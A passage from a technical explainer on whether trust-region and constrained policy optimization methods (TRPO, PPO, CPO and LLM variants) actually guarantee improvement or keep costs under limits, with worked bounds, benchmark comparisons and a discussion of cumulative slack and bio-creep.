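For 13 runs, Ruscio and colleagues also made first-order estimates of how much each update would change leakage, separating the effect of the current gradient from that of the gradients stored by Adam. In each run, the current gradient tended to lower leakage while the stored gradients raised it. In one run, the current gradient contributed −2.7 and the stored gradients +11.2 to a total rise of 10.5. A test of only the current gradient would have missed the main source of the increase.

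The finite size of each step also mattered. In another run, the first-order effects added up to a 0.46 fall in leakage, but leakage rose by 0.14. The slope at the start of an update accounted for most of the large loss increases the researchers sampled, and curvature made some of them worse. For these models, testing the optimizer's actual step would probably catch most of the worst updates, but not all.

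Standard evaluations of language models would still miss temporary drops in performance. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning for these models, lists average performance, forgetting and two measures of transfer as the main metrics. Its forgetting formula compares a task's best earlier score with its final score, using only scores measured at the end of each training stage. A model could therefore fail an old task for most of a stage, recover by the end, and still receive a perfect forgetting score.

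## Trust regions and the promise of steady policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, the reference data go out of date with every update, because the new policy visits different states. An update that seems better when evaluated on the old data can therefore lower the expected return. Trust-region methods cap the size of each update for this reason.

### Old data and new states

Suppose a delivery robot passes two corners on every trip. The old policy never cuts a corner and earns a return of 0.5. Cutting one corner saves time and raises the return to 0.6. But a robot that cuts the first corner reaches the second at high speed, and if it cuts that one too, it tips over and earns nothing. The old policy never reaches the second corner at high speed, so its data contain no sign of the danger.

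The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy all along. The advantage is 0.1 for cutting a corner at normal speed and −0.6 for cutting the second corner at high speed.

Sham Kakade and John Langford built their 2002 analysis of policy updates on an identity that connects these advantages to the difference between two policies. As Achiam and colleagues write it, a new policy π′ and an old policy π satisfy

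J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) E[A(s, a)], with s drawn from d′ and a from π′

Here d′ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later states weighted less. This performance-difference identity is exact, but it requires states from a policy that has not yet run. The surrogate replaces d′ with d, the distribution of states under the old policy, for which data exist.

If the new policy cuts each corner with probability p, the surrogate predicts a return of 0.5 + 0.2p, but the actual return is 0.5 + 0.2p − 0.7p².

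| Probability of cutting each corner | Return predicted by the surrogate | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.513 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 |

The surrogate's prediction is accurate for small policy changes but becomes very inaccurate for large ones. Schulman and colleagues explain why in their proof for TRPO. The surrogate accounts for the first time in an episode that the new policy departs from the old one, but it ignores later departures. If the two policies rarely choose different actions, they are even less likely to do so twice in one episode, so the error shrinks with the square of the change.

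### Guaranteed improvement through a penalty

Kakade and Langford turned this into an algorithm, conservative policy iteration. It finds a policy π′ with a high surrogate return, then moves only part of the way toward it:

π_new = (1 − α) π_old + α π′

In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the return of the mixture is at least

L(π_new) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²

where L is the surrogate estimate of the return and ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any state. The surrogate gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so a small enough α guarantees an improvement. With γ = 0.99, it has to be very small. Even if π′ had the largest possible average advantage in every state, the guarantee would hold only for α below about 0.5%.

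Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks, since each update blends another policy into the last. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies that choose actions at random:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · max D(π‖π′), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The maximum is over states, D is the KL divergence, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action. The penalized update chooses the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. Keeping the old policy makes the penalty zero and the right-hand side equal to J(π), so the largest value of the right-hand side is at least J(π). The new policy's return is at least as high as that value, so with exact advantages, the idealized version of TRPO never lowers the return.

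But such an update can change the policy very little. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600ε. The surrogate gain from a KL divergence of D is at most 200ε√(D/2), so the penalty outweighs any possible gain once D exceeds about 0.000013 in any state. TRPO's usual cap of 0.01 is nearly 800 times larger, and it applies only to the average over states.

### What the practical update guarantees

Schulman and colleagues considered the steps prescribed by the theory prohibitively small, so they replaced the penalty with a cap on the divergence between the old and new policies. Capping the divergence at every state would require a separate constraint for each, so they capped the average across states. The stricter version learned somewhat more slowly on a simple pole-balancing task. With the average cap, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient never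 learned to hop or walk forward.

These changes made the method useful, but they also removed the guarantee of improvement. Achiam and colleagues later calculated what was left. They proved that

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate gain − (2γε/(1 − γ)²) E[TV]

where ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. TV stands for total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. The old policy satisfies the cap and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy within the cap has a gain of at least zero. A cap of δ on the average KL divergence keeps the average TV below √(δ/2). Substituting both gives

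J(π′) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

This is a limit on the damage from one update. The table gives its value for δ = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Largest loss the bound allows in one update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28ε |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7ε |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000ε |

At γ = 0.99, the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. If ε were 1, limiting the loss to one point would require a cap of about five billionths. The bound becomes less informative over longer horizons, because the highest return grows with 1/(1 − γ) while the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

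The cap does little to keep ε small, because it limits only the average divergence across the states the policy visits. If a state makes up one in 10,000 of the policy's visits, the divergence there can reach 100 while adding only 0.01 to the average. An update could therefore change the policy's behavior most in rare emergencies.

### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

Most later work replaced TRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and other coauthors published in 2017. It avoids TRPO's expensive constrained optimization. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

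min( r A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) A )

The clip function replaces values of r below 0.8 with 0.8 and values above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action turned out better than expected, making it more likely raises the objective only until r reaches 1.2. If it turned out worse, making it less likely raises the objective only until r falls to 0.8. PPO usually makes several passes over the same data before collecting more.

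A flat objective removes the incentive to move further, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that every round starts with r = 1, where clipping has no effect. The first step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping and can be any length. If that step moves r far outside the clipping range, the gradient for that sample is zero and nothing pulls r back, as *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) explains.

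Updates on other samples can also push r further out, because all samples share the same network. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found the conditions for this in 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task. It also reports ratios above 4 on almost all tasks, despite the limit of 1.2.

The whole policy can change a lot even when the ratio stays within the limit. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the data contain only the first. An update to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leaves the sampled action's ratio at 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy is infinite because the third action has become impossible. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions.

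In practice, average divergence often stays small. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, PPO repeatedly exceeded its ratio limit but kept the average KL divergence low. Clipping may contribute little to this, since *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that PPO without clipping also kept the average divergence small on eight control tasks when the learning rate was low.

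PPO also kept most of its reward without clipping. When Engstrom and colleagues retuned it without the clip, it scored 831 on the humanoid task, against 806 with clipping. It scored lower on two other tasks, with 2,371 against 2,513 and 2,867 against 3,292. The tuned learning rates were five to eight times lower without clipping, which suggests that short steps produced much of the effect usually attributed to the clip.

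Keeping steps short depends on tuning, though, and can fail. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a policy that found a high reward and narrowed its range of actions around it. A single reward signal far from that range then caused a large update that moved the policy to a region of low reward. Because its range was still narrow, it had almost no chance of finding the high reward again.

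### Thousands of tokens without discounting

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Changing an early token therefore changes every later state. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance when a program checks the final answer, so trainers do not discount later tokens (γ = 1).

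At γ = 1, the penalty in TRPO's bound is infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove that the theoretical trust region then contains only the old policy. They add that a hand-tuned cap may still keep training stable. The penalty is infinite partly because the formula was designed for endless episodes. For responses of at most T tokens, a bound can use T in place of 1/(1 − γ) and remain finite.

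It remains finite but enormous. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards between 0 and 1 and let d be the largest KL divergence at any token in any context. The classical analysis limits the surrogate's error to

T(T − 1)d

With 4,096 tokens and d = 0.0001, the limit is 1,677, although no response can earn more than 1. The limit falls below 1 only if d is under 0.00000006.

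Current training systems would have difficulty meeting that condition even before an update. They usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs. Some models route each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks. Li, Liu and colleagues note that a tiny numerical difference can change the route and lower a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001.

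They then tighten the bound in several ways. The values below are for the same 4,096 tokens and d = 0.0001.

| How the bound treats the change in contexts | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Classical: grows in proportion to the number of tokens, without limit | 1,677 |
| Stops growing at 1, the highest possible total variation | 113.8 |
| Grows only with the square root of the number of tokens | 35.0 |
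| Depends on the KL divergence between whole responses, assumed to be 0.01 | 8.2 |
| Depends on total variation measured directly, assumed to be 0.05 between whole responses | 4.1 |

This is a 409-fold improvement, and Li, Liu and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. But the best value is still four times the maximum reward. The surrogate gain would have to exceed 4.1 to certify an improvement.

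A simpler argument limits how much harm an update can do. If the total variation distance between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses is 0.05, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05. The update in this example might therefore lower the expected reward, but by no more than 0.05. This limit doesn't require a surrogate, but it does require a reliable measure of how much the distribution over whole responses has changed, which is harder to obtain than a ratio for each sampled token.

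### Masking whole responses

Li, Liu and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which compares the generating policy with the policy in training at every token of a response. If the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, the method drops the whole response from the update. Dropping only that token would leave the two policies just as far apart, and the rest of the response would still depend on it.

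The improvement guarantee needs the threshold to hold in every context the model could reach, including those absent from the batch. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that masking removes nothing if this condition holds, and that the bound does not apply if it fails. They therefore recommend using the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70%. By their own argument, however, even one rejected response shows that the condition fails.

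They also derive a bound that does not require this condition, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the guaranteed improvement. At an acceptance rate of 70%, that alone lowers the guaranteed improvement by 0.3 on a scale where the maximum reward is 1.

Masking helped in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME, a competition exam. With PPO's clipping, training was less stable than with unclipped ratios, and the test score fell. With masking, training stayed stable and scores kept improving when the threshold was 0.05 on the largest divergence in a response, or 0.001 on the average. Training failed when either threshold was doubled and used alone, but using both doubled thresholds together worked.

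The successful threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence assumed in calculating the bounds. These runs are evidence that masking stabilizes training, but the improvement theorem does not explain their success. Masking is also more likely to reject long responses, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding it, masking would reject about a third of all 4,096-token responses.

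### Replacing the ratio with a divergence

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep PPO's token-by-token approach but change what it measures. They object mainly that PPO's probability ratios exaggerate changes to rare tokens and understate changes to common ones.

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO's response at limits of 0.8 and 1.2 |
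|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Clips |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Does not clip |

The change that PPO does not clip moves about nineteen times as much probability as the one it does. The paper's method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), blocks a token's contribution to the update if the policy is already too far from the one that generated the data and the update would move it further away. The simplest version measures this distance as the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

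Qi and colleagues first tested DPPO on 1,460 math problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. Training without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. But DPPO also collapsed, despite its trust region, when they measured the policy's distance from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of from those used to generate the responses.

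In a further test, Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to a tiny share of updates. They started with an unconstrained method and blocked only updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response by at least 0.5. This kept training stable, although such updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. Training still collapsed when they blocked only drops of at least 0.8. An average over all updates could easily hide the few that cause collapse.

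In larger experiments on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores than a clipped method based on GRPO, a popular variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim by converting a divergence cap into separate ratio limits for each token. Under ordinary clipping, a token with a probability of 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before its gradient disappears, so BandPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. It outperformed fixed clipping on math benchmarks with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

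### Rising reward and unrewarded behavior

Supporters can reasonably reply that these methods usually work, whatever the bounds allow. Achiam and colleagues write that trust-region steps "usually give monotonic improvements". In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained language models on a number puzzle with PPO and two of its variants. The trained models beat their base models on every reasoning benchmark tested. Qi and colleagues also got higher rewards from a learned model of human preferences. The worst-case bounds are clearly far too pessimistic about reward in ordinary training.

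But reward can rise over a whole run without every step improving it. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the usual gradient estimates, based on about 2,000 actions, with estimates based on ten million. The two often agreed poorly and were sometimes uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Although the agents improved over time, directions that raised the surrogate later in training often lowered the true reward. Using far more data largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO.

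One likely reason is that training keeps measuring the reward. If an update lowers the reward, the next batch of data reflects the drop, and later updates can reverse it. A behavior that the reward does not measure gets no such correction. For example, if a language model trains only on math and gradually stops refusing dangerous requests, its math scores can keep rising.

The performance-difference identity makes the gap precise because it holds for any score, including one for refusing dangerous requests. TRPO chooses an update whose surrogate gain in reward is at least zero, but the same update can have a negative surrogate gain in refusals, which TRPO does not check. Constrained policy optimization adds this check by giving the constraint cost its own surrogate. Steady reward improvement under TRPO is therefore no evidence that the policy still refuses dangerous requests, unless refusing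 also tends to earn reward.

The cap on divergence offers some indirect protection. If an update changes the distribution over whole responses to dangerous requests by at most 0.05 in total variation, the refusal rate on those requests can fall by at most five percentage points, though the next update could lower it by another five. But the developer would have to measure the divergence on dangerous requests, because a cap measured on math problems doesn't limit changes in those responses.

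Total variation also gives little protection against rare harms. In Qi and colleagues' example, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, which shifts less than 1% of the total probability. They consider clipping such changes a flaw because it slows learning. But if that token begins a harmful reply, such replies could become a hundred times as common with almost no effect on the average reward.

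## Constrained policy optimization and its cost limit

If the reward doesn't measure a behavior, the developer has to measure it separately. Achiam and colleagues built CPO on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard framework for doing this in reinforcement learning. In a CMDP, each action brings a cost c as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of a policy is

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + …]

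A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, where the developer chooses the limit d. The goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. A CMDP can include several costs with separate limits, but Achiam and colleagues used only one in their experiments.

### Deriving the update

Ideally, each update would choose the best feasible policy in the trust region. But checking feasibility requires the new policy's cost, so CPO uses a surrogate, as TRPO does for the return. Starting from the old policy π, and with A_C as the cost counterpart of the advantage A, CPO looks for the new policy π′ that solves

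maximize E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d, and an average KL divergence from π of at most δ

where the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. The policy-difference bound behind TRPO also limits the error in this cost estimate, which gives

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, so the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 5,629 ε_C. A policy that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a total discounted cost of 200. With a limit of 10, the bound therefore rules out nothing unless ε_C is below about 0.034.

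The theorem also assumes that the update has a solution. Its bound on cost allows a policy to exceed the limit, so the next trust region may contain no policy that meets the constraint, in which case the theorem doesn't cover the next update. The bound on how much return an update can lose also stops applying once the old policy exceeds the cost limit, because it relies on that policy being one of the permitted choices.

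Achiam and colleagues also derived an update without these gaps. It raises the estimated cost by a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and lowers the estimated gain in return by a similar penalty. If the first policy is feasible, all later ones are too, and the return never falls. But as with TRPO's penalized update, the steps might be very small, so CPO uses a trust region instead.

### The practical algorithm

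Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO replaces the return and cost estimates with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. With x as the change in parameters, the problem becomes

maximize gᵀx, subject to J_C(π) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of the estimated return and cost, and H is the Hessian of the average KL divergence. The dual problem has one multiplier, ν, for the cost limit and another, λ, for the trust region. When both are known, the step is

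x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

Like GEM's projection, CPO's correction uses just enough of the protected gradient to satisfy the constraint. But GEM rules out any step that would increase an old loss to first order, whereas CPO allows the cost to rise up to the limit and requires it to fall if it is already above the limit.

In a two-parameter example, let g = (1, 1), b = (10, 0) and d = 10, and let the trust region allow steps of length up to 0.1.

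| Current cost | Step | Estimated change in return | Estimated cost after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | (0.071, 0.071) | +0.14 | 9.7 |
| 9.4 | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.14 | 10 |
| 10.0 | (0, 0.1) | +0.10 | 10 |
| 10.8 | (−0.08, 0.06) | −0.02 | 10 |
| 12.0 | (−0.1, 0) | −0.10 | 11 |

In the three middle rows, the predicted cost of CPO's new policy is exactly at the limit, so even a small underestimate puts the actual cost over it.

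In the last row, no step in the trust region can bring the cost down to 10. CPO then uses its recovery step, which ignores the return and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

After calculating either kind of step, CPO runs a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold without the linear and quadratic approximations. This catches some errors from those approximations. But the search uses the same batch of old data, so it cannot detect an unlucky sample or dangers in states that only the new policy will visit.

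The final safeguard is cost shaping. CPO trains a small network to predict the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the more complex robots) and adds this prediction to the cost. Because the prediction is never negative, keeping the shaped cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it. The resulting margin depends on the predictor, which changes throughout training.

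The practical algorithm therefore departs from the theorem in several places.

| The theorem assumes | The practical algorithm |
|---|---|
| Exact costs and advantages | Estimates them from a batch of episodes, partly with neural networks |
| An exact solution to the trust-region problem | Solves an approximate problem, then shortens the step if necessary |
| A feasible policy within the trust region | Takes a recovery step when it finds none |

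### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost for touching bombs. They used a simple point robot and a four-legged "ant" for both tasks, and a humanoid for Circle only.

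They compared CPO with a primal-dual method, which subtracts ν times the cost from the reward and adjusts ν after each update:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d))

Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, raise the penalty while the cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below. They aim for a final policy that meets the limit but don't guarantee that policies during training will. In Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method roughly met the limit until the ant learned to run, around iteration 350. The cost then spiked before the penalty had grown enough to control it. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update and kept the cost close to the limit in all five environments. Fixed penalties worked poorly. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 led to massive costs, while a penalty of 5 stopped the ant from learning to earn any reward.

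However, the main learning curves show the shaped cost in every environment except Point-Gather, so they show how well CPO controlled the quantity it constrained, not how often the robots were unsafe. In a separate test of the true cost, shaping almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors. Achiam and colleagues describe CPO without shaping as "nearly constraint-satisfying".

### Safety Gym and later comparisons

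Two years later, a larger test produced less favorable results. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The layout changes every episode, so a robot cannot memorize a safe route. Eighteen of the environments have constraints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and the tests set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode.

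The table gives averages over these 18 environments, with three training runs in each. All values are relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost.

| Method | Return | Final cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost. With the four-legged robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but earned much less reward, and almost none with the four-legged robot. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their results contradict the original comparison.

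The last column matters because the case for CPO depends on safety throughout training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks compare only final policies. The Lagrangian methods were also safer on average during training, although an average can hide brief periods of very high cost.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, counted how many policies produced during training exceeded the limit. Across eight Safety Gym tasks with the two simpler robots, an average of 55% did so for CPO and 53% for PPO-Lagrangian. These figures are compatible with Ray and colleagues' results, because the count includes any policy over the limit, whether by a little or a lot. CPO had no violations on four tasks with the four-legged robot, but it earned at most 1.4% of PPO's return there, so the robot may have learned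 to do very little.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested a method that ignores cost while the policy is safe and uses only a recovery rule when it becomes unsafe. They conclude that recovery alone could explain CPO's performance. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because on the same eight tasks the recovery-only method was unsafe 68% of the time, compared with 55% for CPO, though it usually earned more reward. The constraint seems to help, but not nearly enough to keep every policy safe.

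Two other comparisons also found violations. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, report that CPO failed to meet the limit "in all four tasks", although they list five. If four is correct, at least one was a Circle task of the kind used in the original CPO paper. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *CUP*, averaged ten runs on each of five tasks and obtained these final costs:

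| Task | Limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 120.8 | 112.5 | 131.1 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 76.6 | 83.3 | 40.4 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 42.1 | 54.9 | 49.6 |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 26.1 | 22.9 | 18.2 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50.0 | 43.6 | 41.2 | 53.8 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit on three tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. The large advantage that Lagrangian methods had in Safety Gym therefore does not hold everywhere. The three later papers each introduce a rival to CPO, so their researchers had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune CPO.

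### Why CPO exceeds its limit

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to meet the cost limit to approximation errors. These errors could persist because CPO doesn't correct for past overshoots. Suppose the actual cost after each update is 5 higher than the estimate. With a target of 25, every update would result in a cost of 30. A Lagrangian method would keep raising its penalty until the measured cost came down. This would explain why TRPO-Lagrangian did so much better than CPO in Safety Gym, even though both use trust regions and had the same batch size.

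Sampling error also contributes. For the simpler robots, each Safety Gym batch contained only 30 episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 30, the measured average would typically be off by about 5.5, a large error when the limit is 25. In a small two-dimensional task, Sikchi and colleagues found that CPO's violations increased quickly as they used fewer samples to estimate the cost. But Lagrangian methods are subject to the same error, so it cannot alone explain their advantage in Safety Gym.

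Tuning also affects how well CPO meets its cost limit. In their more complex environments, Achiam and colleagues had to change a setting in the cost estimator because CPO greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. If the estimated gradient is twice the true one, a correction half the necessary size looks sufficient. Ray and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and left out cost shaping, which would probably have reduced the violations. CPO nearly met its limits without shaping in the original experiments, so the lack of shaping is unlikely to explain all of the excess. None of these studies separated the three causes on the robot tasks.

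Xuan and colleagues address the problem by changing the recovery rule. Once the cost exceeds the limit, their method reduces it to a second, lower threshold, which leaves some room for later errors. The method met the limit in all five of their environments. Without the recovery rule, its cost in the point robot's Circle task rose to 15, far above the limit.

### What an average cost can hide

Even a policy that fully complies with the cost limit could be unsafe in some episodes, because the limit applies to average cost. In Safety Gym, a policy could be perfectly safe in 97.5% of episodes and unsafe at all 1,000 steps of the other 2.5%. Its average cost would be 25, which meets the limit, whereas a policy with 26 minor violations in every episode would exceed it.

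Discounting creates another gap. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, an unsafe moment at the end of a 1,000-step episode counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Ray and colleagues avoided this by limiting the undiscounted cost.

One alternative is to limit the probability of a bad episode, for example by requiring that no more than 2% of episodes exceed a given cost. CPO can do this if each bad episode is assigned a new cost of 1 and every other episode a cost of 0. But at a true rate of 2%, a batch of 30 episodes has a 55% chance of containing no bad episodes for the algorithm to learn from.

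Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the average and spread of all episode costs instead. If the total cost C of an episode has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality gives, for any limit ℓ above μ,

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

To guarantee at most a 2% probability of exceeding the limit, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below it. This requirement is very cautious because the inequality behind it holds for every distribution with that average and standard deviation.

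They compared their method, Canary, with two versions of CPO. One counts bad episodes, and the other limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. They trained each method 30 times on an ant with a limited battery, a robot avoiding hazards and a simple grid game. The table shows the share of runs that met the 2% target, averaged over the second half of training, followed by the reward.

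| Task | Canary | CPO counting bad episodes | CPO with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100% / 81 | 0% / 203 | 0% / 123 |
| Hazards | 87% / 4.0 | 0% / 12.1 | 87% / 6.4 |
| Grid | 87% / 0.67 | 7% / 0.96 | 53% / 0.93 |

Bad episodes still occurred much less often with CPO (3% to 6% of the time) than with ordinary PPO (31% to 69%). Canary was the most reliable method overall, but it earned the least reward of the three on every task.

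On the ant and hazard tasks, most Canary runs met the 2% target even though every run violated Canary's own constraint, the Cantelli condition, on average during the second half of training. The average cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on ant and 5.0 on hazard, and the condition requires seven. Meeting the target was still possible because the condition is stricter than necessary. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to their method, but the bound becomes infinite without discounting, and they did not discount costs in these experiments.

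The same results show why a developer should not assume that costs follow a normal distribution. On the ant task, about one in 500 episodes was bad, compared with the roughly one in a billion expected under a normal distribution.

A limit on an episode's total cost can still permit one disastrous step. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the highest cost of any single step. The method tracks the highest cost so far and records only increases in it. If the costs in an episode are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, the increases are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the maximum of 0.7. Because the maximum is written as a sum, existing tools for total costs can be used to bound it.

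An earlier method from the same group limited only the average of this maximum, so some episodes could still be much worse. The new method requires the average plus k times the variance to stay under the limit. Zhao and colleagues report that it handled limits on individual steps significantly better than existing methods in simulated robot tasks.

The guarantee still allows some violations, and high confidence requires a large margin. If the variance is 0.01, setting k to 10 guarantees only that at least half of all episodes stay under the limit. Raising that share to 99% requires k to be about 100, which keeps the average worst step about ten standard deviations below the limit.

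## Comparing with the last step or with a fixed limit

CPO measures every new policy against the same cost limit. GEM and TRPO compare each model only with the one just before it, so any error in one comparison becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### How slack adds up

If update t may worsen the protected loss by at most εₜ, then after T updates

L(θ_T) ≤ L(θ₀) + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

With a slack of 0.0001 per update, 20,000 updates can raise the loss by 2.0. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, a model that typically gave that answer a probability of 0.9 could end up giving it 0.12.

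The total slack stays finite only if the slack shrinks fast enough. A slack of 0.01/t² at update t never adds up to more than 0.0165, whereas a slack of 0.01/t adds up to only 0.105 after 20,000 updates but eventually passes any limit. The error from curvature grows with the square of the step length, so steps that shrink like 1/t keep its total finite while letting the model travel any distance. Errors from a stale or biased gradient shrink only in proportion to the step, so their total can grow without limit.

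Random errors partly cancel. If each update changes the loss by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.0001, the typical total after 20,000 updates is about 0.014 (0.0001 × √20,000). But positive curvature and a noisy projection that removes only part of a conflict always raise the loss. A steady rise of 0.00001 per update, a tenth of the random variation, adds up to 0.2 over the same 20,000 updates.

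Such a rise is also hard to detect with a moving baseline. Suppose each update raises the loss by 0.0001 and the measurement error is 0.001. Comparing each model with the previous one will almost never reveal the rise. Comparing with an accurately measured starting loss will show a rise of 0.005 after 50 updates, which is five times the measurement error.

### Creep in medical software

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. Some drug trials only require a new drug to be not much worse than the current one. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, treatments can gradually get worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same process for updates to diagnostic software.

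An update could lower sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) by up to 5 percentage points, provided the other improved. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated with each update. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Both declined steadily under a policy that compared each proposal with the latest approved model. Requiring each proposal to be acceptable relative to every previously approved model controlled the decline.

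Comparing proposals only with the initial model has a different weakness, since it doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The policy that compared them with the initial model did about as badly as approving everything, because a model could lose most of the gains and still match the original. The policy that compared them with the latest model had the best average performance.

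### The baseline GEM gave up

GEM's stated baseline is the model at the end of the previous task, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato replaced it with the model from one update earlier. If the checks were exact, the new rule would be slightly stricter, because it would also protect improvements made during the current task.

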